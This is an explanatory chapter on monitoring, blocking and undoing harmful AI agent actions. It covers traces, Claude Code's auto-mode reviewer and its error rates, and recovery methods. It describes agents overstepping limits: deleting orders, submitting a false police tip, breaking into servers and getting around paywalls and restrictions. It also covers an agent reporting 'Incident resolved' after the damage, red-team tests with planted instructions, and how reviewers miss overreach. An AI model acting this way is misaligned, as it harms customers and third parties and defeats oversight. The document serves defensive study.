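Suppose the shop has checked its agent's permissions but overlooked a tool that can delete orders. The damage then depends on whether software recognizes the deletion, either just before it happens or soon afterwards. The software works mainly from the trace, the step-by-step record of the agent's model calls, tool calls and results.

### What a trace holds

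These lines come from an imagined run in which the 2 a.m. agent makes the wrong choice:

```
02:09:41  model call  48,210 tokens in, 310 out       6.2 s  ok
02:09:47  tool call   count_orders status=pending     0.3 s  ok: 412
02:09:48  model call  48,540 tokens in, 275 out       5.1 s  ok
02:09:53  tool call   delete_orders status=pending    0.8 s  ok: 412 deleted
   ...
02:11:20  tool call   error_rate service=checkout     0.2 s  ok: 0.4%
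02:11:21  model call  49,120 tokens in, 160 out       3.4 s  ok: "Incident resolved"
```

The full trace can also include the text behind each line, such as the log entries the model read and the diagnosis it wrote. An engineer can work out from it when the orders disappeared and which call removed them. It won't show that customers had already paid for those orders unless the agent looked that up.

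Each line describes a span, the tracing term for an operation with a start, an end and a link to the larger operation it belongs to. These links let an engineer see which subagent made a call and which request started that subagent. But one harness might store the tool's name in a field called "tool" and another in "function_name", so a search that works on one harness's logs would find nothing in the other's.

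OpenTelemetry, the open standard the shop can use to export its logs, has conventions for naming these fields. For example, a tool's name goes in `gen_ai.tool.name`, and the number of tokens the model read goes in `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. If the shop runs one agent on Claude and another on Codex, and both harnesses follow the conventions, a single search can find every call to `delete_orders`. The conventions cover only how a call is described, so the shop still has to decide which calls to worry about.

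### Runs that finish smoothly with the wrong result

Ordinary monitoring raises an alarm when a program crashes, returns errors or takes too long. In this trace, every call succeeded and the error rate fell to 0.4%. The run was also quick and cheap, so a dashboard that ranked runs by speed or cost would put it near the top.

Zhu and Cai call an agent's work verifiable only if evidence outside the model's own account can confirm that the work succeeded, followed the rules and had no harmful side effects. The error rate is outside evidence of success, but it doesn't show whether the agent followed the rules or caused harm elsewhere. To catch the deletion, the shop has to check something other than the fault the agent was asked to fix.

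The most direct way to spot a bad action is to check the final state. A small program could count the orders every minute and compare the total with the previous one, allowing for new orders and customer cancellations. At 2:10 the total would be 412 too low, and the program could call the engineer. This check requires no information about the agent, so it would also catch a deletion by a faulty script or an employee. But it detects only changes that affect what somebody thought to count. If the agent had changed prices instead, the number of orders would still be right.

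Unusual tool use is another signal. If an agent has worked for 60 nights without calling `delete_orders`, the first call should raise an alarm, even if nobody can yet tell whether it was a mistake. This works well for an agent with a narrow job. It doesn't catch a rollback at the wrong moment, because that looks like the good rollbacks before it. A new model may also set off many alarms because it works differently.

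Monitoring cost mostly helps catch agents that are stuck. An agent that retries the same failing command for three hours uses far more tokens than usual, but one that wrongly deletes orders finishes early. Unusually cheap runs may therefore be worth checking too, though many are cheap only because the task was easy.

Staff can also read a sample of traces. If the agent does damage once every 20 nights and someone reads a random one in ten of the nightly traces, they will find a damaging run about once every 200 nights. It makes more sense to read every trace in which the agent changed production and to sample from the rest.

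### Before the action or after it

Software that blocks an action has to decide within seconds, before anyone can see the result, while software that detects a bad action afterwards can read the whole trace and compare the database before and after. But PocketOS lost its database and backups in nine seconds, so an alarm after one minute would have been too late.

Early detection still limits damage that spreads. If the shop learns at 2:11 that 412 orders are gone, it can stop the agent and start restoring them before the warehouse begins work. By nine, some customers may already have ordered elsewhere. How quickly a company finds bad actions is therefore worth measuring separately from the share it eventually finds.

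### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

The best-documented blocking system is auto mode in Claude Code, whose reviewer model doesn't receive the agent's explanations. Anthropic built it because users were accepting 93% of permission prompts, which the company took as a sign that many had stopped reading them.

Many actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code lets the agent use tools that can't change anything, such as file search, and follows any narrow rules the user has set. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because developers can inspect those later. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost any command.

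Everything else goes to the reviewer, which works in two stages. First, the model gives a one-word answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. Most actions pass at this stage. If the answer is to block, the model considers the same material again, reasoning step by step before it decides.

Under its instructions, the reviewer judges an action by what it would actually do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer judges the script's contents, which helps with requests such as `python3 setup.py` that look harmless to a person. It then checks the action against more than twenty block rules and a short list of exceptions, and asks whether the user authorized it. Anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorized. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorize deleting a whole batch. One block rule covers searching stored credentials for a token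 that works, which is roughly what the agent at PocketOS did.

These defaults suit a developer at a desk better than the shop's agent. They block production deployments, and a rollback might well count as one. At 2 a.m., the only "user" message is an alert about server errors, which doesn't authorize much. The shop would have to tell the reviewer in advance which rollbacks are permitted, or it might block the right fix as well as the wrong one.

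Subagents need extra care because the main agent's instructions look like a user's request to anything that reviews the subagent. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and reviews the subagent's actions again when the subagent returns its results. A separate filter scans tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

### Ten harmful actions among 10,000

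Anthropic published the reviewer's error rates in March 2026. On 10,000 real tool calls by its own staff, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of a company.

Suppose a company's agents take 10,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful in the way the 52 real ones were:

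| | Harmful actions that get through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 10 | 0 |
| First stage only | 0.7 | 849 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |

With both stages, only about eight of roughly 48 blocks a day stop something harmful, or one in six. That would be tiresome if a person had to look into each block, but in auto mode the agent usually finds another way to do the task, so a false alarm leads to just one more attempt. The second stage removes about 800 false alarms a day but lets one more harmful action through. In total, about twelve harmful actions a week get past both stages.

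The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%, or roughly one to three misses a day in the example. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. They therefore exclude overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also find harder to spot.

The assumed rate of ten harmful actions in 10,000 may be too high. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting around a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, though monitoring can count only the cases it recognizes. If only one action in 10,000 were harmful, the reviewer would still block 40 harmless ones a day, and only about one block in fifty would be justified.

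The shop's agent takes 50 actions a night and does damage about once every 20 nights. With a reviewer that performed at the same rates, it would do damage about once every four months. The reviewer would also block a harmless action about once every five nights. Most of these blocks would hardly matter, but if the reviewer blocked the rollback, the checkout would stay broken until the agent found another fix or someone woke up.

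### Later tests, and OpenAI's reviewer

In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger comparison between auto mode and people. A research company had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission prompt per session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so professionals protecting their own systems would probably do better. Auto mode's result is less affected by this problem, but clearly dangerous commands are easier to recognize than actions that seem helpful and go too far.

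Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, comparable to deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports auto mode only weakly, because users chose the mode themselves and may have used auto mode for different work.

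Apollo Research, a company that tests AI models for safety, then tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and told Anthropic which ones got past it. After Anthropic improved the reviewer, mostly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second test included attacks that Anthropic had never received, so the reviewer probably hadn't just learned to recognize particular examples.

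Auto mode did much worse in a stress test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarized in besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* Across 128 scenarios, it let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. At those rates, auto mode would let through eight of the ten harmful actions in the example each day and block almost 2,000 harmless ones.

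The summary's figures imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the reviewer, presumably because auto mode allows edits inside the project without a check. The reviewer missed 70% of the bad actions that did reach it. The scenarios varied how much an action affected and how risky the environment was, so they probably contain many more borderline cases than ordinary work does. According to the summary, its figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that the miss rate depends heavily on the kind of mistake, and that a company can't assume Anthropic's rate applies to its own agents.

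The August post also includes a comparison with OpenAI's Auto-review by Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic had commissioned to test both products against planted instructions. It ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against every model:

| Model and setting | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models with no reviewer | 0.09% on average |
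| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access and no reviewer | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as a success for auto mode, but the Claude models resisted nearly all of these attacks without it, so the test provides little evidence of how good Anthropic's reviewer is. It provides more evidence about OpenAI's reviewer, since attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 70% less often with Auto-review on. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser instead of either company's, so some of the usual safeguards were missing. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the post appeared. Newer models have since replaced all of those in the table.

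### A false murder tip

Blocking depends on a reviewer being in place and recognizing the action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes a number of actions that went ahead. It sorts them into four groups:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have.
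- Claude got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- Claude used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its tool for fetching web pages.

The best-known case belongs to the second group. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was running an automated test that required it to make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. Claude filled in the form as a possible witness, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer.

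Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The company said these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The word "destructive" might have covered a false statement to the police, but a model could easily interpret it as deleting or breaking things.

No alarm went off that night. The agent had found a form, filled it in and submitted it without an error. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the tip in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after Claude sent it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, and they hadn't known about it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

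The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Most of the delay was in detection, so faster reporting alone would have shortened it by little more than a week.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects and were much less serious than the break-ins during its security tests. The tip had little effect partly because a spam filter unrelated to Anthropic caught it. If the tip had been worded slightly differently, a detective might have spent days looking for the witness.

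Some of the other cases involved websites run by federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House, but didn't name the organizations in the report. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* describes a case that became public later in October and may be one of those in the report. Claude had requested a token for a dashboard of Georgia vote counts, data that is normally sold. It didn't reach or change any voter registration records.

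Anthropic attributes most of these actions to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This rules out tests that need the live web.

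### How long it takes to find an old action

The tip turned up while Anthropic was searching large numbers of its records. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three break-ins by Claude (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic later explained that the AI agent it had used for that search had missed a set of runs with internet access. Staff came across these runs in August while preparing records for METR. They included a fourth break-in, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

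Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million. Claude read all of these and found the same four incidents, but nothing else as serious. No team of people could have read that much, so this is good evidence that software can search old traces thoroughly, but weaker evidence that it can spot a bad action in time. The search also depended on knowing what to look for. Anthropic published these results on September 9, nearly three weeks before it found the tip. Either the search didn't include that test, or the tip didn't count as serious enough to report.

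Anthropic also added a faster check over the summer. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. That might have stopped the break-ins, but probably not the tip, because browsing real websites was part of the test. A simple rule against submitting forms to police and government websites would have stopped the tip, but someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

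A reviewer model has a better chance of catching a case that nobody foresaw. The tool call contained the form's text, and a language model can't have seen anyone on a street in Philadelphia, so a reviewer could have recognized the statement as false without reading the web page.

### When agent and reviewer make the same mistake

Critics object that a reviewer built on a similar model will have the same blind spots as the agent. If the agent mistakes the pending orders for test data, the reviewer may too.

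Auto mode reduces this risk because its reviewer doesn't receive the order records or the agent's diagnosis, so it is less likely to repeat the agent's mistake about them. A version Anthropic tested that also received the agent's messages and the tool results was worse at catching overreach.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

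Adding a person may not help much with the dangerous commands that software misses. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, auto mode let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only 6 of those. They refused 137 of the 937 that auto mode blocked, a rate almost three times as high. The commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people to spot as well.

The best second check therefore works differently from the first. A program that counts orders can't mistake them for test data, because it doesn't interpret them. A reviewer from another company might also make different mistakes, though the published tests don't show how different.

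### A record of actions without the reasons

A trace shows what an agent did and often includes the model's written reasoning, but that reasoning may not be why it acted. In the break-ins, the models attacked real systems after being told they were in a simulation, though belief in the simulation can't have been the whole explanation for one run by Claude Mythos 5. When Anthropic edited that run's transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm and still attacked.

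The same experiment shows how an investigator can learn more than the trace alone shows. The shop could replay its agent's run up to 2:09 on a staging copy, with a note in the order table that the customers have paid. If the agent still deletes the orders, mistaking them for test data was not the only problem. One replay proves little because the model may choose differently each time. The shop also needs access to the same version of the model.

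An agent's reason for attempting an action matters less when the goal is to block it. Anthropic argues that checks on actions and checks on reasoning complement each other. Checks on actions may catch a model that hides its intentions but attempts something a rule forbids, and checks on reasoning may reveal the harmful intent behind an action that looks harmless.

### Customer data in the trace

Recording everything creates a new store of sensitive data. The shop's traces would contain customers' names, addresses and messages, and any passwords that a faulty program wrote to the log. If the shop sends its traces to a monitoring company, that company's staff may be able to read them too, and a thief could steal them from either company.

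The shop can reduce the risk by recording less. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, tools should leave out message text by default, and the shop can mask card numbers and passwords before it stores anything. Times, tool names and token counts are enough to detect the first call to `delete_orders` or a run that costs ten times the usual amount, but not a false witness statement, because without the text it looks like any other form submission.

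Companies can also limit whose traces they study. Anthropic limited its comparison of real sessions to accounts that had agreed to let it use their data.

A time limit on storage is a harder choice. The shop could keep the full text for 30 days and only the times, tool names and token counts after that. This would protect customers reasonably well and leave plenty of time to investigate a deletion that somebody notices the next morning. But under the same policy, Anthropic would have erased the text of the false tip about six weeks before it started looking.

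## Whether a wrong action can be undone

If the shop's order count sets off an alarm at 2:11, the engineer can start repairs before the warehouse opens. How much they can repair depends on what failed. The harness or sandbox may have crashed mid-task. A tool may have returned an error, perhaps because the release system was busy. Or every call may have succeeded, but the agent took the wrong action, such as deleting the pending orders.

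Resuming a session only recovers from a crash. After a tool error, the model still has to decide what to do next. A wrong action that succeeded looks like any other finished step, and the resumed session continues from it.

Pan and colleagues make similar distinctions in their paper on reliability engineering. They classify a broken tool as a component failure, retrying without limit or asking for help too late as a failure of the agent's loop, and an unauthorized action as a failure of conduct.

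### A change that may or may not have happened

Crashes can also cause wrong actions. Suppose the faulty release subtracted some sales from the stock count twice, and the agent issues a database command to add 412 items back. The harness sends the command but crashes before it logs a result. The new harness finds the request with no result recorded. The database may never have received the command, may have finished it, or may still be running it. If the agent repeats a command that went through, the shop will offer 412 items it doesn't have.

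Engineers call an action idempotent if it has the same effect whether it happens once or several times. Setting the stock to 1,000 is idempotent, but adding 412 is not. But using fixed values everywhere isn't a full solution, because setting the stock to 1,000 again at 2:20 would remove any sales since 2:14 from the count.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, measured how often agents repeat actions in such situations. The study simulated six services, including billing, email and software deployment, and recorded every effect, so a second charge counted even if the agent later refunded it. The six strongest of nine models, among them GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, did well with one kind of fault and badly with others:

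| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| The action succeeded, but the reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The action succeeded, but the server reported an error | 8% |
| The request was still on its way when the agent gave up waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

After a timeout, these models nearly always checked whether the action had taken effect before retrying. This works if only the reply is missing. But if the request is still on its way, the check finds nothing, the agent sends another, and both take effect. Li proves that checking alone can't solve this unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. The agent can't distinguish a request that will never arrive from one that will arrive after the check, so an agent that reliably finishes the task in the first case will duplicate the action in the second.

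In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the agent reported the task as completed, so an engineer who read only the final report would have had no reason to look further.

### Keys, checks and retry limits

An idempotency key is a label that the harness sends with a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. When Li changed the simulated services so that every action accepted a key, agents attached one in 98% of runs, and the share of runs with duplicates fell from 28% to 4%. None of the 432 delayed requests that agents repeated with the same key took effect twice. The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first request without a key or changed the key when they retried.

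Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, combine keys with checks in a program around each tool:

1. Send the action with a key.
2. If the answer is a clear success or a definite failure, stop.
3. If it is unclear, wait briefly and check whether the whole intended result is there.
4. If it is there, report success. If it is definitely missing, send the action again with the same key. If the check is inconclusive, wait and check again.
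5. After a fixed number of attempts, report failure.

The last step is risky because the program also reports failure when the outcome is unknown. Someone who reads "failure" may then repeat the action by hand. The shop's version should report "unknown" in that case and call the engineer.

The harness must also be able to recover the key after a crash. Mansoor and colleagues compute the key partly from the time, so a new harness that recomputed it too late would get a different key and could repeat the action. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) leaves the time out, but then two intentionally identical refunds count as one. It seems safer to pick a random key for each intended action and log it before sending the request.

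Many services don't accept keys. If such a service guarantees an answer within a short time, the agent can wait that long before it checks. In Li's test with a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes cut the share of runs with duplicates from 61% to 1%. With delays of up to two hours, even an hour's wait left duplicates in 16% of runs, and the shop would have lost an hour of sales to the outage by then.

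A retry limit keeps an agent from calling a broken service indefinitely, but a single retry can charge a customer twice. Retries can also come from outside the model, because many software libraries automatically resend a request after a timeout. When Li added automatic retries, the share of runs that performed every action exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The shop should switch off automatic retries for any tool that changes something and doesn't accept idempotency keys.

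A change that stops halfway is the hardest to repair. Sah and colleagues interrupted four kinds of task at different moments, including a schema migration, which changes a database's structure. They counted only runs in which the same agent had finished the task without the interruption. When the interruption came before the change began, about 77% of runs recovered, whatever the method. When it came after the change, 43% recovered with plain retries and 75% with a check first. When it came halfway through, no runs recovered with plain retries or keys. With a check first, 26% recovered, all of them in one of the four tasks, and no method repaired the half-finished migration. The shop can avoid some of these cases by using a database that applies either the whole change or none of it.

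Companies that build their own harness can leave much of this record-keeping to a durable workflow engine such as Temporal. The engine stores the result of every finished step. After a crash, it reruns the program from the beginning but uses the stored results instead of repeating those steps. The agent therefore doesn't have to call the model again for decisions it has already made. Anthropic's session log serves a similar purpose. With either one, an action may run again if the crash comes before its result is recorded, so developers still need to make the action safe to repeat.

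### From sagas to undo for agents

An idempotency key ensures that an action happens only once, but it doesn't help if the action was wrong. The shop can reverse a wrong action only if it prepared a way to do so beforehand.

The simplest preparation is a snapshot, a saved copy of a system's state. But restoring it also erases every change made since. If the engineer restores the 2 a.m. copy of the order database at 9 a.m., the 412 orders return and seven hours of new orders disappear. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) reproduced this problem with small text files, where restoring the saved copy always erased a colleague's later edit. Merging the versions kept both people's work if they had edited different paragraphs. To keep both the old and new orders, the shop should restore the snapshot to a separate database and copy back only the missing orders.

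With delayed deletion, the system hides data for a day or two before erasing it. A dry run shows what a command would change without changing it. If the agent meant to delete two test orders, a dry run that lists 412 orders would expose the mistake. The dry run wouldn't help if the agent had misdiagnosed the problem but the command matched the number of orders it expected to delete.

Some actions cannot be undone, only offset by a later action. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem described the saga, a long transaction split into short steps, each with a compensating action. If a shop's program reserves an item, charges the customer and then fails to book a courier, it compensates in reverse order, refunding the charge and then releasing the item. The customer's bank statement still shows the charge and the refund, and the account may have been overdrawn before the refund arrived.

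Researchers have adapted this idea to language models. According to *POLAR* (2026), SagaLLM writes the compensating actions when it plans the task and runs them in reverse order if something fails. *POLAR* itself works out the recovery steps before an action and shows them to whoever must approve the action. *Atomix* (2026) delays effects that can wait and compensates for those already released. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) logs every tool call and looks for a compensating action after an error.

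If RAC finds no way to undo a tool's action, it treats the tool as having no side effects. This is wrong for the shop, because an email tool has no "unsend" and would count as harmless. Waghmare and Sufi treat an unknown tool as irreversible, which causes more interruptions but is much safer.

Agent systems that can undo a wrong action are still rare. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer could undo effects outside the agent's own system.

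### Two undo systems under test

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes an undo system for agents that repair cloud outages without human help. An agent runs commands in batches of at most 20. The system records the state before each batch and afterwards calculates a severity score from alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the score has risen, an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the last. The system refuses commands it can't reverse or replaces them with ones it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

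STRATUS, using GPT-4o, solved 9 of 13 simulated outages when it could undo failed repairs and retry. It solved three when it could retry but not undo, and two when it had a single attempt. A failed repair often makes the outage worse, and without undo the next attempt has to start from that worse state. The exact figures mean little today because the test had only 13 problems and used an old model, but the reason undo helped should still apply.

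The severity score wouldn't have saved the shop's orders, because deleting them lowers the error rate, so the score falls and the system keeps the change. The ban on irreversible commands might have saved them, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not catch every destructive action. Undoing an action also doesn't protect customers from its effects in the meantime. In one of the paper's examples, a bad repair doubles the severity from 15 to 30 before the system returns it to 15.

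*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent return to an earlier checkpoint when it is stuck. It restores both the files and the agent's context, and adds a note about what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 62.2% to 87.8%. Of 50 runs that had already failed, rewinding rescued 30%, while continuing without rewinding rescued 8%.

A variant that restored the agent's context but not its files succeeded on only 43.9% of tasks, well below the agent that couldn't rewind at all. An agent apparently copes better with its mistakes if it remembers making them. This is a concern in production because a harness can always cut back an agent's context but can only partly restore the outside world, as *Revisable by Design* (2026) points out. AgentRewind restores only files in the agent's workspace and can't undo a network request or a change at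 an outside service.

The agents in this test also got feedback on the first requirement they failed to meet. The shop's agent gets no such message about missing orders, so little would prompt it to rewind.

### What the shop could take back

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help. And nobody outside may have seen the change or acted on it. By these conditions, the 2 a.m. agent's possible actions sort roughly as follows:

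| Action | Class | Possible repair | What the repair leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back the release | Reversible, if both versions can read the database | Install the newer release again | Any checkouts that failed in between |
| Hide the pending orders | Reversible until someone acts on the gap | Show them again | A delay |
| Delete the orders, with a separate backup | Compensable | Copy the missing orders back | Late parcels, and customers who have ordered elsewhere |
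| Refund the orders | Compensable | Ask the customers to pay again | Fees, and customers who refuse |
| Restart the servers | Irreversible, but usually minor | Let customers try again | Requests that the restart cut off |
| Delete the orders, with no backup | Irreversible | Rebuild some from payment records | Missing details |
| Send cancellation emails | Irreversible | Send a correction | Customers who have read the first email |
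| Leak a password | Irreversible | Change the password | Anything a thief has already copied |

The same deletion appears in two classes because its class depends on what the shop had prepared beforehand. The class can also change with time. Hidden orders are easy to restore at 2:15, but by noon the warehouse may have sold the goods to someone else.

Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that can change something, they put 115 in the least reversible of five classes. These ratings are drafts. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 tools with help from an AI model, only 75 of the new ratings matched the draft, and nearly all the others were stricter. The tool counts don't show how often agents use each tool, and irreversible calls were rare in Anthropic's data on API customers.

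Sorting actions by whether they can be undone may save fewer approvals than expected. Waghmare and Sufi applied their rules to 1,209 recorded runs without an attack. The rules would have required approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 times for a rule that required it before every change. Their rules also require approval for compensable actions, and for any action that could send data out after the agent has read some. A shop that let its agent take compensable actions without approval would get fewer requests, but it would have to accept that some customers would never return mistaken refunds.

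### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

Alexey Grigorev described the DataTalks.Club deletion in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a post in the newsletter alexeyondata. On the evening of February 26, 2026, he was moving another website to AWS with Claude Code and Terraform. Claude had advised keeping the two projects' infrastructure separate, but Grigorev combined it, which saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

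Terraform keeps a state file, a list of everything it manages. Grigorev had changed computers, and the file was still on the old one. Without the file, Terraform began to create the infrastructure again. Grigorev noticed, stopped it and told the agent to remove the duplicates, then copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked the folder, which replaced the current state file with one that listed the live course platform. It then proposed running `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list, because that would be "cleaner and simpler" than removing the duplicates individually. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it run.

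The command deleted the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. It also deleted the automatic snapshots. Resuming the session would have been useless because nothing had crashed and the command had completed as instructed.

Around midnight, Grigorev bought a faster AWS support plan, which added about 10% to the bill. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table held 1,943,200 rows. If the snapshot was from 2 a.m. that day, about 21 hours of submissions would have been missing, though Grigorev doesn't mention a gap.

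The deletion wasn't reversible under Waghmare and Sufi's second condition, because Grigorev couldn't restore the data without AWS and hadn't known that AWS still had a copy.

Grigorev then made several changes:

- Some backups are now outside Terraform's control, and their storage keeps earlier versions of deleted files.
- Every night, a program restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a simple query on it. Grigorev keeps that copy until the next night's is ready.
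- Terraform and AWS both block deletion of the database until someone removes the protection.
- The state file is in shared storage instead of on a laptop.
- The agent may no longer run Terraform commands or write files. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands personally.

Grigorev changed the agent's setup as well as the backups, contrary to some later accounts. In a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, he takes responsibility for the loss and argues that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

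### Whether recovery can replace prevention

Recovery has an advantage over the other safeguards because nobody has to foresee the mistake. A separate copy of the orders helps whether the agent misread a log, followed an attacker's text or ran the right command against the wrong list. STRATUS also shows that undo can make an agent more useful by letting it try repairs that might fail.

But recovery has to be quick or rarely needed. An agent that causes damage once every 20 nights will cause it about 18 times a year. If each repair took a day, as it did at DataTalks.Club, the shop would spend about 18 days a year on repairs. A reviewer model that reduced the damage to once every four months would cut that to three days.

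Recovery also works only on things the shop controls. The shop can restore an order, but it can't make a customer forget a cancellation email or return after buying elsewhere, and it can't take back a leaked customer list. WSO2, the software company behind RAC, acknowledges this limit and recommends human approval, or no agent at all, for actions that are irreversible and would be costly to make up for. It adds that RAC doesn't solve the problem of wrong results that raise no error, as with the shop's pending orders.

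A wrong action is harder to undo when it is detected late. Suppose the shop adopted Grigorev's nightly restore test but kept no older backups. If it noticed the missing orders after three days, the restored copy would lack them too. The test query would still have succeeded every night, because it checks only that the database can be read. The shop needs to keep backups for longer than its mistakes are likely to go unnoticed. That can be months, since Anthropic took 72 days to find the false police tip and about seven months to find one of the break-ins.

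Finally, recovery depends on preventing the agent from deleting the backups. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, a single command deleted the data and the backups that the owners had counted on. Deletion protection helps against a hasty command, but Grigorev notes that anyone with the right access can switch it off from the command line. An agent with an administrator's credential has that access. The shop should keep at least one copy in a separate account that the agent can't log in to. It can also include a dummy backup when it tests what the agent's credential can delete.
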